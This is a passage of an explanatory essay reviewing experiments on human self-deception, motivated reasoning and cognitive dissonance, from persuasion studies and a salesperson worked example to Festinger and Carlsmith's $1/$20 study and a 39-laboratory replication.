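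Some participants could choose 10 of the 30 questions and learn whether they had answered them correctly. The persuaders had answered 79.7% of their chosen questions correctly, and the estimators 67.4%. The persuaders had been right on about the same share of the whole quiz, so their choices were representative and the gap doesn't show that they sought flattering feedback. The estimators' choices were skewed toward questions they had got wrong, perhaps because people who want to know their score look up the answers they are unsure of.

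Soldà and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory, and this time the persuaders did seek out good news. Their samples made them look 12 points better than they were, while the estimators' samples made them look 4.5 points worse. Relative to their actual scores, the persuaders' estimates of how they had done were also 2.8 questions higher than the estimators'. However, part of that difference arose because the persuaders happened to score slightly lower. The estimates themselves differed by 1.7 questions, which was not statistically significant with so few people.

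Being free to choose one's feedback seems to matter at least somewhat. Online, the persuaders' estimates were clearly too high compared with the estimators' only when both groups could select their own feedback. With no feedback, or with the same 10 questions for everyone, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. But when Soldà and colleagues directly tested their prediction that the gap would grow as people gained more control over their information, they found no clear evidence for it.

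These results are harder to interpret than the Munich ones because the persuaders gave their estimates after writing an essay about how well they had done. Their confidence may have risen because they expected to persuade, because they had seen more encouraging feedback, or because they had just spent several minutes listing reasons to think well of themselves.

According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the experiment in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) asked 306 people online to write a speech about a fictional man named Mark. They could earn a bonus for being persuasive. Some had to make him seem likable and some unlikable, while others could describe whatever impression they formed. Before writing, they watched short videos of Mark and could stop after any of them. For some viewers, he began by returning a lost wallet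 and recycling and ended by punching a friend and catcalling, while others saw the reverse order.

People who had to make Mark likable stopped watching sooner if the good videos came first. They came away with a better opinion of him, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. Likewise, people who had to make him unlikable stopped sooner if the bad videos came first, came away with a worse opinion of him, and gave more convincing speeches. The biased viewing came before the speech, so they weren't persuading themselves by writing it. They also didn't have to suppress anything they knew, because someone who stopped after the video with the wallet never saw the one with the punch.

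Von Hippel told Scientific American that people seem to understand intuitively that they will convince others more easily if they convince themselves first. But people may also have stopped watching early just because they had enough material. A writer who has to produce a flattering speech and has already seen three flattering videos has little reason to watch more. Her good opinion of Mark would then be a side effect of saving time. The result still matters for understanding sincere misinformation, since she ends up believing something false because of what someone paid her to say, but it is weaker evidence that she convinced herself in order to persuade others.

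### Does confidence persuade?

The theory also requires that believing a claim makes a person more convincing. Confident people tend to do well socially. In 2012, Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that others regard overconfident people as more competent and give them higher status. Von Hippel and colleagues followed 894 Australian schoolboys for two years. Those who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, though they had no better mental health and did not become better athletes. Overrating their intelligence did not make boys more popular. But boys who overrate themselves at sport may also be funnier or better-looking, and an observational study can't separate these influences.

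Schwardmann and van der Weele solved this problem by raising some contestants' confidence at random. After the first bets, the computer showed each contestant a ball from one of two virtual urns. If she was in the top two, the ball came from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones. If she was not, it came from an urn with 5 black and 15 red. A contestant who began at 62% and followed the laws of probability should have moved to 83% after a black ball and to 35% after a red one. Since each contestant had a one-in-four chance of seeing a ball of the wrong colour, two equally good people might go into their interviews with quite different levels of confidence by luck alone.

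In the interviews, each of the 144 contestants sat opposite four employers in turn and said one sentence to each, giving the percentage chance that she had been in the top two. She said nothing else, so she couldn't mention the ball. The employer then had a few seconds to study her face. Employers came from the group that had not known about the interviews, and they could win €10 by judging the contestants accurately.

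Employers gave contestants who had drawn a black ball estimates about 5.7 points higher than equally ranked contestants who had drawn a red one. This works out to 0.32 points in the employer's estimate for each extra point of private confidence, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.57. The working paper's summary gives 0.22, which is the simple correlation between confidence and ratings, but the estimate based on the random draw is 0.32 in both versions of the paper.

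Some of this advantage might come from the number contestants said aloud, since a more confident person names a higher one. Comparing contestants who had named the same number lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.29. Schwardmann and van der Weele concluded that verbal and nonverbal channels matter about equally, but their figures seem to favour the nonverbal one. An extra point of private confidence raised the spoken number by only about a quarter of a point, and an extra point in the spoken number raised the employer's estimate by 0.28, so the spoken number accounts for about 0.07 of the total. The rest presumably came from voice, face and posture, as Trivers would expect, although the margins of error are wide enough to leave this uncertain.

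This is the best evidence that private confidence persuades people, but the gain from self-deception is small. If learning about the interviews raised confidence by 4 to 6 points, and each point raised employers' estimates by 0.32 points, self-deception would raise those estimates by only 1.3 to 2 points. That may be enough to decide a close contest for €15, but it would otherwise be hard to notice.

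Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for the gain directly in their second experiment. Half of the 200 contestants knew about the interviews when they placed their first bets, and the other half found out only afterwards. The informed contestants did no better with employers. By the end of the interviews the two groups were also almost equally confident, which suggested to the researchers that the late group had caught up as soon as they heard the news. If so, a few minutes is enough for confidence to shift in this way. But the late group had also just told four people how well they had done, which may itself have raised their confidence.

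The theory also predicts that sincerity should help more when listeners are better at spotting liars. In a third of the sessions in the first experiment, employers took a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and touching one's face. Confidence then made no measurable difference, and the employers seemed able to tell who had done well. This would count against Trivers's theory, but by chance only 7 of the 48 contestants in these sessions drew a ball that didn't match their true rank, too few to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Schwardmann and van der Weele reported the result for completeness and drew no conclusion from it.

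Soldà and colleagues reported that more confident people also wrote more convincing essays. Online, reviewers rated the persuaders about half a question higher than the estimators. This shows an effect of confidence only if the order of the tasks affected the essays solely by changing what people believed. But the estimators had just been trying to judge themselves accurately, and may have written more cautiously for that reason alone. Soldà and colleagues called the assumption restrictive. They stated the effect of confidence outright in the working paper, but in the abstract of the published article they describe the evidence for it as only "suggestive".

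Confidence can help in a brief encounter, but Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. None of the employers or reviewers had a second meeting with the people they judged, so these experiments can't show what happens when listeners find out that the confidence was unjustified.

### From a good opinion to a lie

These experiments show that people's judgments shift toward what they need to argue while they are still uncertain of the truth. The Munich contestants had solved some puzzles but didn't know how the other three had done, and they leaned toward the flattering guess. Soldà's quiz-takers were in a similar position, and Smith's viewers could stop watching before they learned anything inconvenient. The salesperson in the washing-machine example, however, has read the service log, and the experiments don't show whether people abandon a fact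 they already know. The nearest thing to a lie in the Munich data is some evidence that they don't, since contestants who named a figure 14 points above their private one still held the lower one when they had money on it.

Schwardmann and van der Weele use "self-deception" to mean a change in confidence that comes from the consequences of holding a belief rather than from the evidence. They call the term a useful metaphor and don't claim that their contestants held two contradictory beliefs.

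It is also unclear how much of the drift depends on trying to persuade an audience. Someone who has to argue for a tax policy will think of arguments for it, and these might sway her even if she had no wish to convince anyone. To separate the two effects, Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, paid some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and paid other people only to summarise the arguments for one side. If people deceive themselves in order to persuade, the persuaders' views should move further than the summarisers'. If both groups move equally, exposure to one-sided arguments is enough to explain the change.

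Zhang and Rand published the finished work in *Cognition* as *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025), a title that states their conclusion. That conclusion matters most for Smith's speeches and Soldà's essays, where people gathered or wrote down favourable material before anyone measured their confidence. It matters less for the Munich experiments, where contestants had no arguments to collect and had written nothing when they placed their first bets. They may still have spent the time before betting remembering the puzzles they had solved.

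## Motivated reasoning: how a wanted conclusion shapes the use of evidence

Even the Munich participants who had nobody to persuade were overconfident, so people don't need an audience to lean toward a flattering conclusion. Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wanted conclusion influences how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence, and the wish to persuade is only one possible motive for it. A salesperson may want the washing machine she sells to be reliable because she earns commission on it, because she recommended it to her sister, or because she wants to think she works for a decent firm.

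In the 1970s many psychologists doubted that wishes affected reasoning. For example, a student who fails a test after years of passing them and calls it a bad test may have good grounds for thinking so. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) tried to settle the argument by describing how a wish could affect reasoning. Researchers still typically start from her distinction between two kinds of goal.

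### Accuracy goals and directional goals

A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Someone choosing a washing machine for herself mostly has an accuracy goal, and the person selling it to her on commission has a directional one.

Experimenters often create an accuracy goal by telling people that they will have to justify their judgement to others. People then rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the warning worked only if people heard it before they saw the evidence. Those who heard it afterwards, but before giving their judgement, presumably could no longer take in what they had skimmed. Tetlock and Boettger also found that people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because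 they had thought harder about it.

In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They search their memory for facts and rules that support that conclusion, and combine these into new arguments where necessary. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

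Several experiments fit this limit. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some extraverts and introverts to think that extraversion was an advantage, and others to think that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their view of themselves toward the favored trait, but the extraverts still thought themselves far more extraverted than the introverts did. Gilovich found that sports fans whose team had lost regained their faith in it when he reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game, but lost faith when there was no fluke to blame.

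Klein and Kunda showed people a student who had answered every question in a history quiz correctly. Those who expected him to be their opponent rated his knowledge lower than those who expected him to be their partner. They justified the lower rating by assuming that the average student was good at such quizzes and that luck played a large part. Even so, they judged him better than average, because a perfect score is hard to explain away.

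People can more easily convince themselves of a claim they want to believe when the claim is vague. Dunning and colleagues found that people rate themselves above average more often on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on clear-cut ones, and that the tendency weakens when people have to use a specific definition. Similarly, a salesperson who has read that 60 of every 100 machines go a year without a repair would find it hard to believe that 90 do, but she could easily come to believe that the machine is "reliable" by deciding that a reliable machine is one that seldom leaks.

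### Where the bias gets in

Wanting a conclusion to be true can influence what evidence a person looks for, when she stops looking, how critically she examines what she finds, and what she remembers of it later.

Kunda suggested that a motive might only affect which question people ask themselves. Someone who wants to be extraverted asks herself whether she is extraverted, and people tend to answer a question by looking for examples that fit it. Snyder and Cantor had people read a long description of someone's behaviour and asked them, days later, whether this person would suit a particular job. People reported more facts that fit an extravert when the job suited an extravert, and more that fit an introvert when it suited an introvert, though they had no obvious reason to prefer either answer. If Kunda is right, the salesperson's customers may be helping to convince her by asking "Is it reliable?"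 all day, because each time she thinks of machines that ran well.

People also search for rules of reasoning that support the conclusion they want. Ginossar and Trope gave participants a puzzle in which a witness says that the taxi in a hit-and-run accident was green. Suppose that 15 of every 100 taxis are green and that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the taxi was green is then only 41%, because the witness would mistake many of the other taxis for green ones. Most people ignore how common green taxis are, but participants who answered as if they were the green company's lawyer took it into account when it helped their client. The motive improved their reasoning, although it may just have made them think harder about everything.

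Stopping the search for evidence early is the simplest bias, since it requires no bad arguments. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski describes reaching a conclusion as "freezing" the search for further possibilities, and argues that people's goals affect when this happens. Smith's viewers, for example, switched off the videos of Mark once they had seen what they needed.

Sherman and Kunda had participants read a detailed description of research showing that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy caffeine users who read that it sped up the disease, and light users who read that it slowed it down, were less convinced than the others. They listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound. Despite this bias, they still recognised which parts of the method were stronger.

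Memory is harder to study, because people may reconstruct what they have forgotten. Ross and colleagues persuaded some participants that brushing their teeth was bad for them, and these people then remembered brushing less often in the recent past than people who had heard that it was good for them. They may have inferred how often they had brushed from their new opinion of brushing, rather than searching their memories selectively. Recall speed is somewhat better evidence of selective search. Sanitioso and colleagues found that people who had come to value introversion were quicker to recall introverted episodes from their own lives and slower to recall extraverted ones.

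People don't always forget unwelcome information. Wyer and Frey told some people that they had done badly on an intelligence test, then gave everyone a report with arguments for and against such tests. Those told they had done badly thought less of the tests but remembered more of the arguments for them, possibly because they had been trying to refute those arguments.

### Ten reports on one machine

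A worked example shows how much effect these biases can have. Suppose a salesperson thinks a new washing machine is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Ten shops have tried it, and each has sent in a short report. A favourable report is twice as likely if the machine is reliable, and an unfavourable one is twice as likely if it is not.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. She begins at 1 to 1. Each favourable report should double her odds and each unfavourable one halve them. After five of each, the changes cancel, and she should still be at 50%.

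Now suppose that she counts the unfavourable reports at half weight. Each of them then divides her odds by the square root of 2, about 1.41, instead of by 2, so it takes two of them to halve her odds. The favourable reports multiply her odds by 32, and the unfavourable ones divide them by 2 to the power of 2.5, or about 5.7. She ends at odds of 5.7 to 1, a probability of about 85%, even though she read every report and adjusted her odds in the right direction each time.

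Other biases can have a similar effect. If she reads all ten reports fairly but a month later remembers all five favourable ones and only three unfavourable ones, her odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. If she reads only the five favourable reports and treats them as typical, she reaches 97%. A researcher who knew only that she was now about 85% sure could not tell whether she had weighed the reports unfairly or forgotten some of them.

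Stopping early works differently. Suppose she reads the reports as they come in, weighs them properly, and stops as soon as the favourable ones are two ahead, when she is 80% confident that the machine is reliable. If she is prepared to read for long enough, a reliable machine will always reach that point, and an unreliable one will reach it a quarter of the time. So four out of every five machines that reach it are reliable, and her confidence is justified. But she will sincerely recommend one in four of the unreliable machines, when she would have learned the truth by reading more. Her confidence is mistaken only if someone has arranged the reports, for example a manufacturer who puts the good ones on top, and she assumes they are in random order.

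The example also shows Kunda's limit. If all ten reports are unfavourable, a salesperson who gives unfavourable reports half weight ends up with a 3% probability that the machine is good, and a fair reader with 0.1%, so both conclude that it is bad. With three favourable reports and seven unfavourable ones, the fair reader is at 6% and the salesperson at 41%. Half weight is a large bias, but it affects the conclusion much more when the evidence is mixed.

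### Learning the stakes before or after the evidence

If motives work mainly by affecting how people take evidence in, a motive should influence people more if they have it while reading the evidence than if they acquire it afterwards. Lawsuits are a natural place to test this, because both sides usually read the same documents. In an experiment reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) and described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), pairs of participants received 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Participants knew that both members of the pair had the same material.

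Each participant guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral person would think fair. The pair then had half an hour to settle. The defendant started with $10, and each dollar stood for $10,000 in the case. Every failed five-minute round cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied and each side's fees came to $25,000.

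Some participants learned their side before they read the testimony. Others learned it only after reading the testimony and making their guesses. Both groups bargained over the same money and knew their roles when they did, so a simple wish to win would have affected them equally. Pairs who knew their sides while reading settled less often. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of this and related work, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information and that it causes negotiations to fail.

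After fees, the judge's decision left the motorcyclist with $5,560 and cost the driver $55,560, so any early settlement between these amounts would have been better for both. If the two had cared only about money and differed only in their guesses about the award, the motorcyclist's guess would have had to exceed the driver's by more than $50,000 to rule out an early deal that both preferred. Biased forecasts alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the failures to settle. People may also have held out because they thought the other side's offers were unfair, or because they expected the other side to be more reasonable in the next round.

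Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on laboratory computers. Participants who knew their role from the start again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. Their Bayesian analysis compared the original finding with no effect and, given the new data, assigned most of the credibility to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nonetheless count the replication as a success, which seems generous, since only the direction of the result held up. In their analysis, how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the entire effect. In the original experiment, people rated those arguments after bargaining. If the replication kept that order, some may have rated their own arguments highly because they had just spent half an hour defending them.

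Paid advice is closer to the salesperson's case. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client and earn a commission that depended on the recommendation. Advisers who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards, although the money was the same. Gneezy and colleagues argue that the early group could deceive themselves and still feel ethical, whereas the late group had already formed an opinion and would have had to go against it knowingly. This is plausible, but an adviser who knows from the start which investment earns the commission may not bother to compare the two, and would then give biased advice without having come to believe anything about either.

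These experiments suggest that motivated reasoning is more likely to give people sincere false beliefs than to make liars believe their own lies. A liar is like the late group because she knew the truth before she had to argue against it. The Munich contestants did become more confident even though they heard about the interviews only after solving the puzzles, but unlike a liar, they had never known the truth about how they ranked.

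A liar might still come to believe her own claim through what she reads after she starts lying. The salesperson in the earlier example has read three favourable reports and seven unfavourable ones, weighed them fairly, and knows there is only a 6% chance that the machine is reliable. She now starts selling it, and from then on discounts bad news. If the machine is unreliable, about two of every three new reports will be unfavourable. If she gives unfavourable reports half weight, those two cancel the favourable one, so on average her odds that the machine is reliable do not change however much she reads. If she gives them quarter weight, every three reports raise her odds by a factor of about 1.4, and she reaches 50% after some 24 reports. So her belief drifts toward her pitch only if the bias is strong enough to outweigh the evidence, which here means discounting unfavourable reports by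 more than half.

### Ordinary updating from different starting beliefs

People who treat the same evidence differently may have started with different beliefs. This was the main objection to motivational explanations in the 1970s, and it still applies to many findings that look like motivated reasoning. For example, a salesperson who has sold good machines for twenty years has honest reasons to doubt a bad report about them.

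A salesperson who believes that a machine is reliable can even have honest reasons to think that a tester who reports otherwise is incompetent. Suppose that half of all testers are careful and always right, and the other half toss a coin. The salesperson starts out 90% sure that the machine is reliable. If a report is favourable, there is a 64% chance that its tester was careful. If it is unfavourable, the chance is only 17%. She judges research by whether she agrees with its results, even though she has no wish either way.

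In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each group found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted its view, as the salesperson with no preferred conclusion would. But the two groups also ended further apart than they had started, which her example doesn't predict. After one favourable and one unfavourable report, she is back at 90%, and a customer who started at 10% is back at 10%.

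That is some evidence against ordinary updating, although a more complicated set of starting beliefs might also make people's views diverge. Kunda points out that Lord and colleagues gave their participants criticisms of the studies. After reading one study, before seeing any criticisms, people on both sides moved toward its conclusion.

One way to test the objection is to compare people who have the same beliefs but different interests. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the risks as minor. The design assumes that the men knew as much about caffeine as the women, but women who like coffee may have read more about its effects on women.

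The experiments on bargaining and advice are more convincing than evidence from working life mainly because they assign interests at random. A coin toss that makes someone the motorcyclist gives her no information about the accident, and her beliefs before the toss should on average match those of the people who became drivers. Spamann (2024) cites research showing that lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean toward their own side, but lawyers have some choice about whom they represent and may take cases they already believe in.

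Random assignment rules out different starting beliefs, but it doesn't prove that wanting a particular conclusion caused the bias. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a university cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. Although they were told to be fair and objective, their judgements shifted toward the side they were working for. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because, as Engel and Glöckner had pointed out, the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have any reason to favour that side. He sees it as coherence-based reasoning. On this view, the role only decides which story people try first, and they make sense of conflicting evidence by settling on one story and then adjusting how much weight they give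 each piece until everything fits.

This is close to Kunda's suggestion that a motive may do little more than determine which question people ask. It would also explain why good intentions help so little. People became less biased about capital punishment when they were asked what they would have thought of a study if its results had been the opposite, but not when they were told to be objective. Autor describes a similar follow-up to the motorcycle case, in which participants who had to list the weaknesses of their own side were much less biased. Such a simple exercise would help people who had never looked at the other side's story, but it would do little for people who were distorting the evidence because they badly wanted to win.

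However, a bias that lasts may still have begun with a motive. A wish may determine how someone reads a document, and the opinion she forms may remain when the wish has gone. For the question of whether deceivers come to believe their lies, the persistence of a bias matters more than its cause. Persistence suggests that people are sincere, as it did when the financial advisers kept their habits after leaving the industry. A salesperson who read the service log with her commission in mind might still think well of the machine after she had moved to another shop and started selling refrigerators.

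## Cognitive dissonance: changing a belief to fit what one has said

Motivated reasoning mostly affects people while they are still taking in evidence. It explains little about a salesperson who has read the service log, knows that the figure is 60, and has just told a customer that it is 90. In 1957 the American social psychologist Leon Festinger published a theory that addresses such cases. It holds that inconsistent thoughts or acts cause a discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, which people try to reduce. The salesperson thinks poorly of the machine but has just called it reliable. Since she can't take back what she said, she can reduce the discomfort by coming to think better of the machine.

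Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, proposed that dissonance, and with it the pressure to change a belief, depends on *D*/(*D* + *C*). Here *D* stands for everything that clashes with the statement, such as her low opinion of the machine, and *C* for everything that fits with it, such as her reasons for making it. A good reason for lying therefore makes the lie less uncomfortable. If her manager pays her well for the pitch, she can explain to herself why she gave it without supposing that she meant it.

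Suppose that her low opinion of the machine counts for 4 (all the weights here are invented). A $1 commission is a poor reason to mislead someone and counts for 1, so the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. A $20 commission counts for 12, so the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. Now suppose she decides that the machine is fairly good, and the clash shrinks from 4 to 1. The ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.5 with the small commission and from 0.25 to 0.08 with the large one, so changing her mind relieves more discomfort when the commission is small.

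The theory therefore predicts that the more a liar is rewarded for lying, the less she will come to believe the lie, and that her belief will change most when the reward was only just enough to make her speak. In 1953 the psychologist Herbert Kelman found that a large reward changed opinions less than a smaller one, although he had expected the opposite. However, more people had agreed to make the statement when the reward was large, so the groups were not comparable.

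### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting 12 spools on a tray, emptying it and filling it again, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended he was studying whether people did better if someone had told them beforehand that the tasks were fun. He said the assistant who usually told the next participant this couldn't come that day. He offered some students $1 to take the assistant's place and be on call in future, and others $20, a lot of money for students in the 1950s.

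The student then told a young woman in a waiting room, who was working for the experimenters, how enjoyable the tasks were. She replied that a friend had found the experiment boring and advised her to get out of it, and most students assured her that it was really very interesting. A control group did the same dull tasks but never had to recommend them to anyone.

Afterwards an interviewer asked all the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. He didn't know which group each student was in, and he appeared to be conducting a separate survey of the department's experiments. Festinger and Carlsmith analysed the answers of 20 students in each group. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group and −0.05 among the students paid $20, a difference that could easily be chance. The students paid $1 gave an average of +1.35. If the amount paid made no difference, a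 gap this large between the two paid groups would appear about 3 times in 100. The effect size (*d*) was about 0.7.

Festinger and Carlsmith checked whether the students who earned $1 liked the tasks more because they had worked harder at their speech and talked themselves into it. They secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who didn't know the payments judged how positive and convincing each student had been. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every rating, so greater effort at persuasion does not explain the difference in liking.

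The students could also have relieved their discomfort by deciding that the lie served an important purpose. The $1 group rated the experiment as more scientifically important than the $20 group did, though the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The groups gave almost the same answers when the interviewer asked how much they had learned about their own abilities, a question unrelated to the lie.

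A weakness of the experiment is that Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 students, 7 from the $1 group and 4 from the $20 group. Two of the 7 had told the woman that the tasks were boring and that they had been hired to say otherwise. People who refuse to go along with a lie are probably the least likely to come to believe it, so leaving them out makes the $1 group look more persuadable. If all 11 had rated the tasks as the control group did, including them would have cut the gap between the paid groups from 1.4 points to about 1.

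The students may also have been insincere in the interview. A student who had misled someone for a dollar had more to be embarrassed about than one who had done it for twenty, and he might have called the tasks interesting to avoid looking foolish, even to a stranger. Festinger and Carlsmith did more than most researchers to separate the interview from the lie, but nobody paid the students for an honest answer or asked them again a month later. Even if their answers were sincere, the students on average went only from finding the tasks slightly dull to finding them slightly interesting.

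### Choice and harm

Researchers call this kind of procedure induced compliance. They lead people to make a counterattitudinal statement, one that goes against their own view, and then measure their attitude. They soon replaced payment with another way of varying the pressure. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) attributes the change to rival explanations for the payment studies' results. From the late 1960s, experimenters typically asked students to write an essay for a policy they disliked, reminding some that they were free to refuse and simply telling the others to begin.

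According to the theory, being ordered to write an essay, like being paid $20, gives a person sufficient reason for writing it, while someone who could have refused has to find a reason in her own opinions. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus wrote essays about it. Ten wrote in favour of the ban by choice, ten in favour under instruction, and ten against it by choice. Those who had freely argued for the ban changed their opinions far more than the others. The effect size was 2.40, which would mean that the average person in this group changed more than about 99% of the people in the other two.

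Cooper and another psychologist, Russell Fazio, argued in 1984 that inconsistency alone doesn't cause dissonance, and that people feel it when they hold themselves responsible for a bad result they could have foreseen. On this view, the students in the 1959 experiment were uncomfortable because they had sent a stranger to spend an hour on spools and pegs. This version seems to fit lying well, since most serious lies harm somebody. It also implies that the salesperson should feel more pressure to believe in the machine after a customer buys it than after one leaves without buying.

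Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues disputed the requirement in 1996 and 2000 papers that reported signs of dissonance when the statement harmed nobody. But *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists four experiments from these papers that had only 10 to 13 people per group. Those groups are too small to settle the question, though Croyle and Cooper's were no larger.

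### Thirty-nine laboratories

Because so much of the evidence came from small groups, Vaidis and colleagues repeated the 1983 experiment with far more participants and some improvements. Outside experts approved the design and main analyses before anyone collected data. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and nearly all the laboratories asked students for their opinions at least a week beforehand to measure change directly.

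In the laboratory, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. A committee supposedly wanted arguments on both sides and already had enough against the rise. Two laboratories used other unpopular ideas, harder exams in Norway and 6 a.m. classes in Iran. The students fell into three groups:

- **Free choice, essay for the policy.** The experimenter reminded them that the task was voluntary and asked whether they were willing. They signed a form stating that they would receive their compensation whether or not they wrote anything.
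- **No choice, essay for the policy.** The experimenter told them to begin.
- **Free choice, neutral essay.** They agreed freely, as in the first group, but suggested other topics for future committees to look into. Croyle and Cooper had instead asked their third group to defend its own view, which might have strengthened that view.

Everyone had up to five minutes to write. Vaidis and colleagues then excluded students who had guessed the purpose of the study, who would not be at the university the following year, or whose session had gone wrong. They also excluded a laboratory in Oman where more than half of the participants refused the task or had a disrupted session. This left 3,822 students. The averages were as follows, with higher opinion scores meaning more support for the policy.

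| | Free choice, essay for the policy | No choice, essay for the policy | Free choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students giving a final opinion | 1,448 | 1,343 | 1,031 |
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Opinion beforehand (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Opinion afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, where both were measured | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
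| Felt conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The students who could refuse felt freer than those who were simply given an instruction, but this made no difference to their opinions afterwards. The effect of choice on final opinion was *d* = −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.04. The effect on change in opinion was 0.017, with a range from −0.07 to 0.11. Two earlier meta-analyses had estimated the effect of induced compliance at 0.51 and 0.81, much larger than either estimate here.

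Students who had argued for the policy by choice did become more favourable to it than those who had written a neutral essay, by *d* = 0.26 on final opinion and 0.31 on change, or about half a point on a nine-point scale. The neutral writers had also moved by about half a point, for reasons unconnected with arguing for the policy, so only about half of the movement among those who argued for it came from the essay. At 2.6 out of 9, the students who had argued for the policy were still firmly against paying higher fees.

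In earlier studies, researchers usually excluded people who didn't write what they were told to, sometimes about a fifth of a group. Vaidis and colleagues kept such students in the main analysis, because those who feel most strongly are the most likely to disobey and the least likely to change their minds. The same objection applies to Festinger and Carlsmith's exclusion of some students. When Vaidis and colleagues removed the disobedient students, the effect of choice on final opinion was still only 0.015. The results also didn't differ significantly between laboratories.

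The results also failed to support the theory's explanation of why people change their minds. Students who had argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the neutral writers, as the theory predicts, but those with a free choice felt no worse than those without one. If discomfort had caused the change, statistically adjusting for it should have narrowed the gap in attitudes between those who had argued for the policy and the neutral writers. Instead the gap grew from 0.46 points to 0.51 after adjusting for discomfort, and to 0.63 after adjusting for conflict. Among the students who had freely argued for the policy, those who felt worst were the most opposed to it afterwards.

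These last results are weaker evidence than the comparison of groups. The students described their feelings only after giving their opinion, and some may already have relieved their discomfort by changing it. The students who most hated the policy probably also found the essay most unpleasant and were the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the study to trace the role of feelings, and they draw no firm conclusion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that the effect of the essay tends to support the core of the theory. The effect is consistent with the theory, but people might also change their minds after writing such an essay because they infer their view from their own words or because their own arguments persuade them.

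### Did the students without a choice feel free?

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the no-choice group had felt too free. Its average rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If these students felt they could have refused, they would also have experienced dissonance and changed their minds, just as the free-choice group did. Pauer and colleagues suggested that the group felt this free because laboratories now tell every participant that taking part is voluntary, which they stressed less in the 1980s, and because people are used to being asked for consent, for example when websites want to store cookies.

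Sleegers and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the replication, replied that nobody has established how little choice a person must feel for dissonance to disappear. They collected 61 earlier studies that had measured felt choice. In nine of them, the no-choice group had felt freer than the replication's no-choice group, yet the researchers had interpreted the results as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues were sympathetic to the point about consent forms, but noted that other researchers have continued to publish studies with similar procedures.

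The objection works only if choice affects opinion once it passes a threshold, and more choice beyond that makes no difference. If people changed their minds more the freer they felt, the two-point gap in perceived choice between the groups should have produced at least some difference in opinion. If there is a threshold, nearly everyone in the no-choice group must already have passed it. But ratings of choice in that group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.78, so plenty of students must have felt that they had little choice. Presumably they would have pulled down the group's average opinion change, unless the threshold is very low.

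Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that students who had argued for the policy changed their minds more if they felt freer. This fits the theory better than the main result does. However, these feelings weren't randomly assigned. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, someone who strongly opposes higher fees may both resent the task and keep their opinion, so the two could be correlated without either causing the other. Among the neutral writers the relationship was reversed, which the theory doesn't explain.

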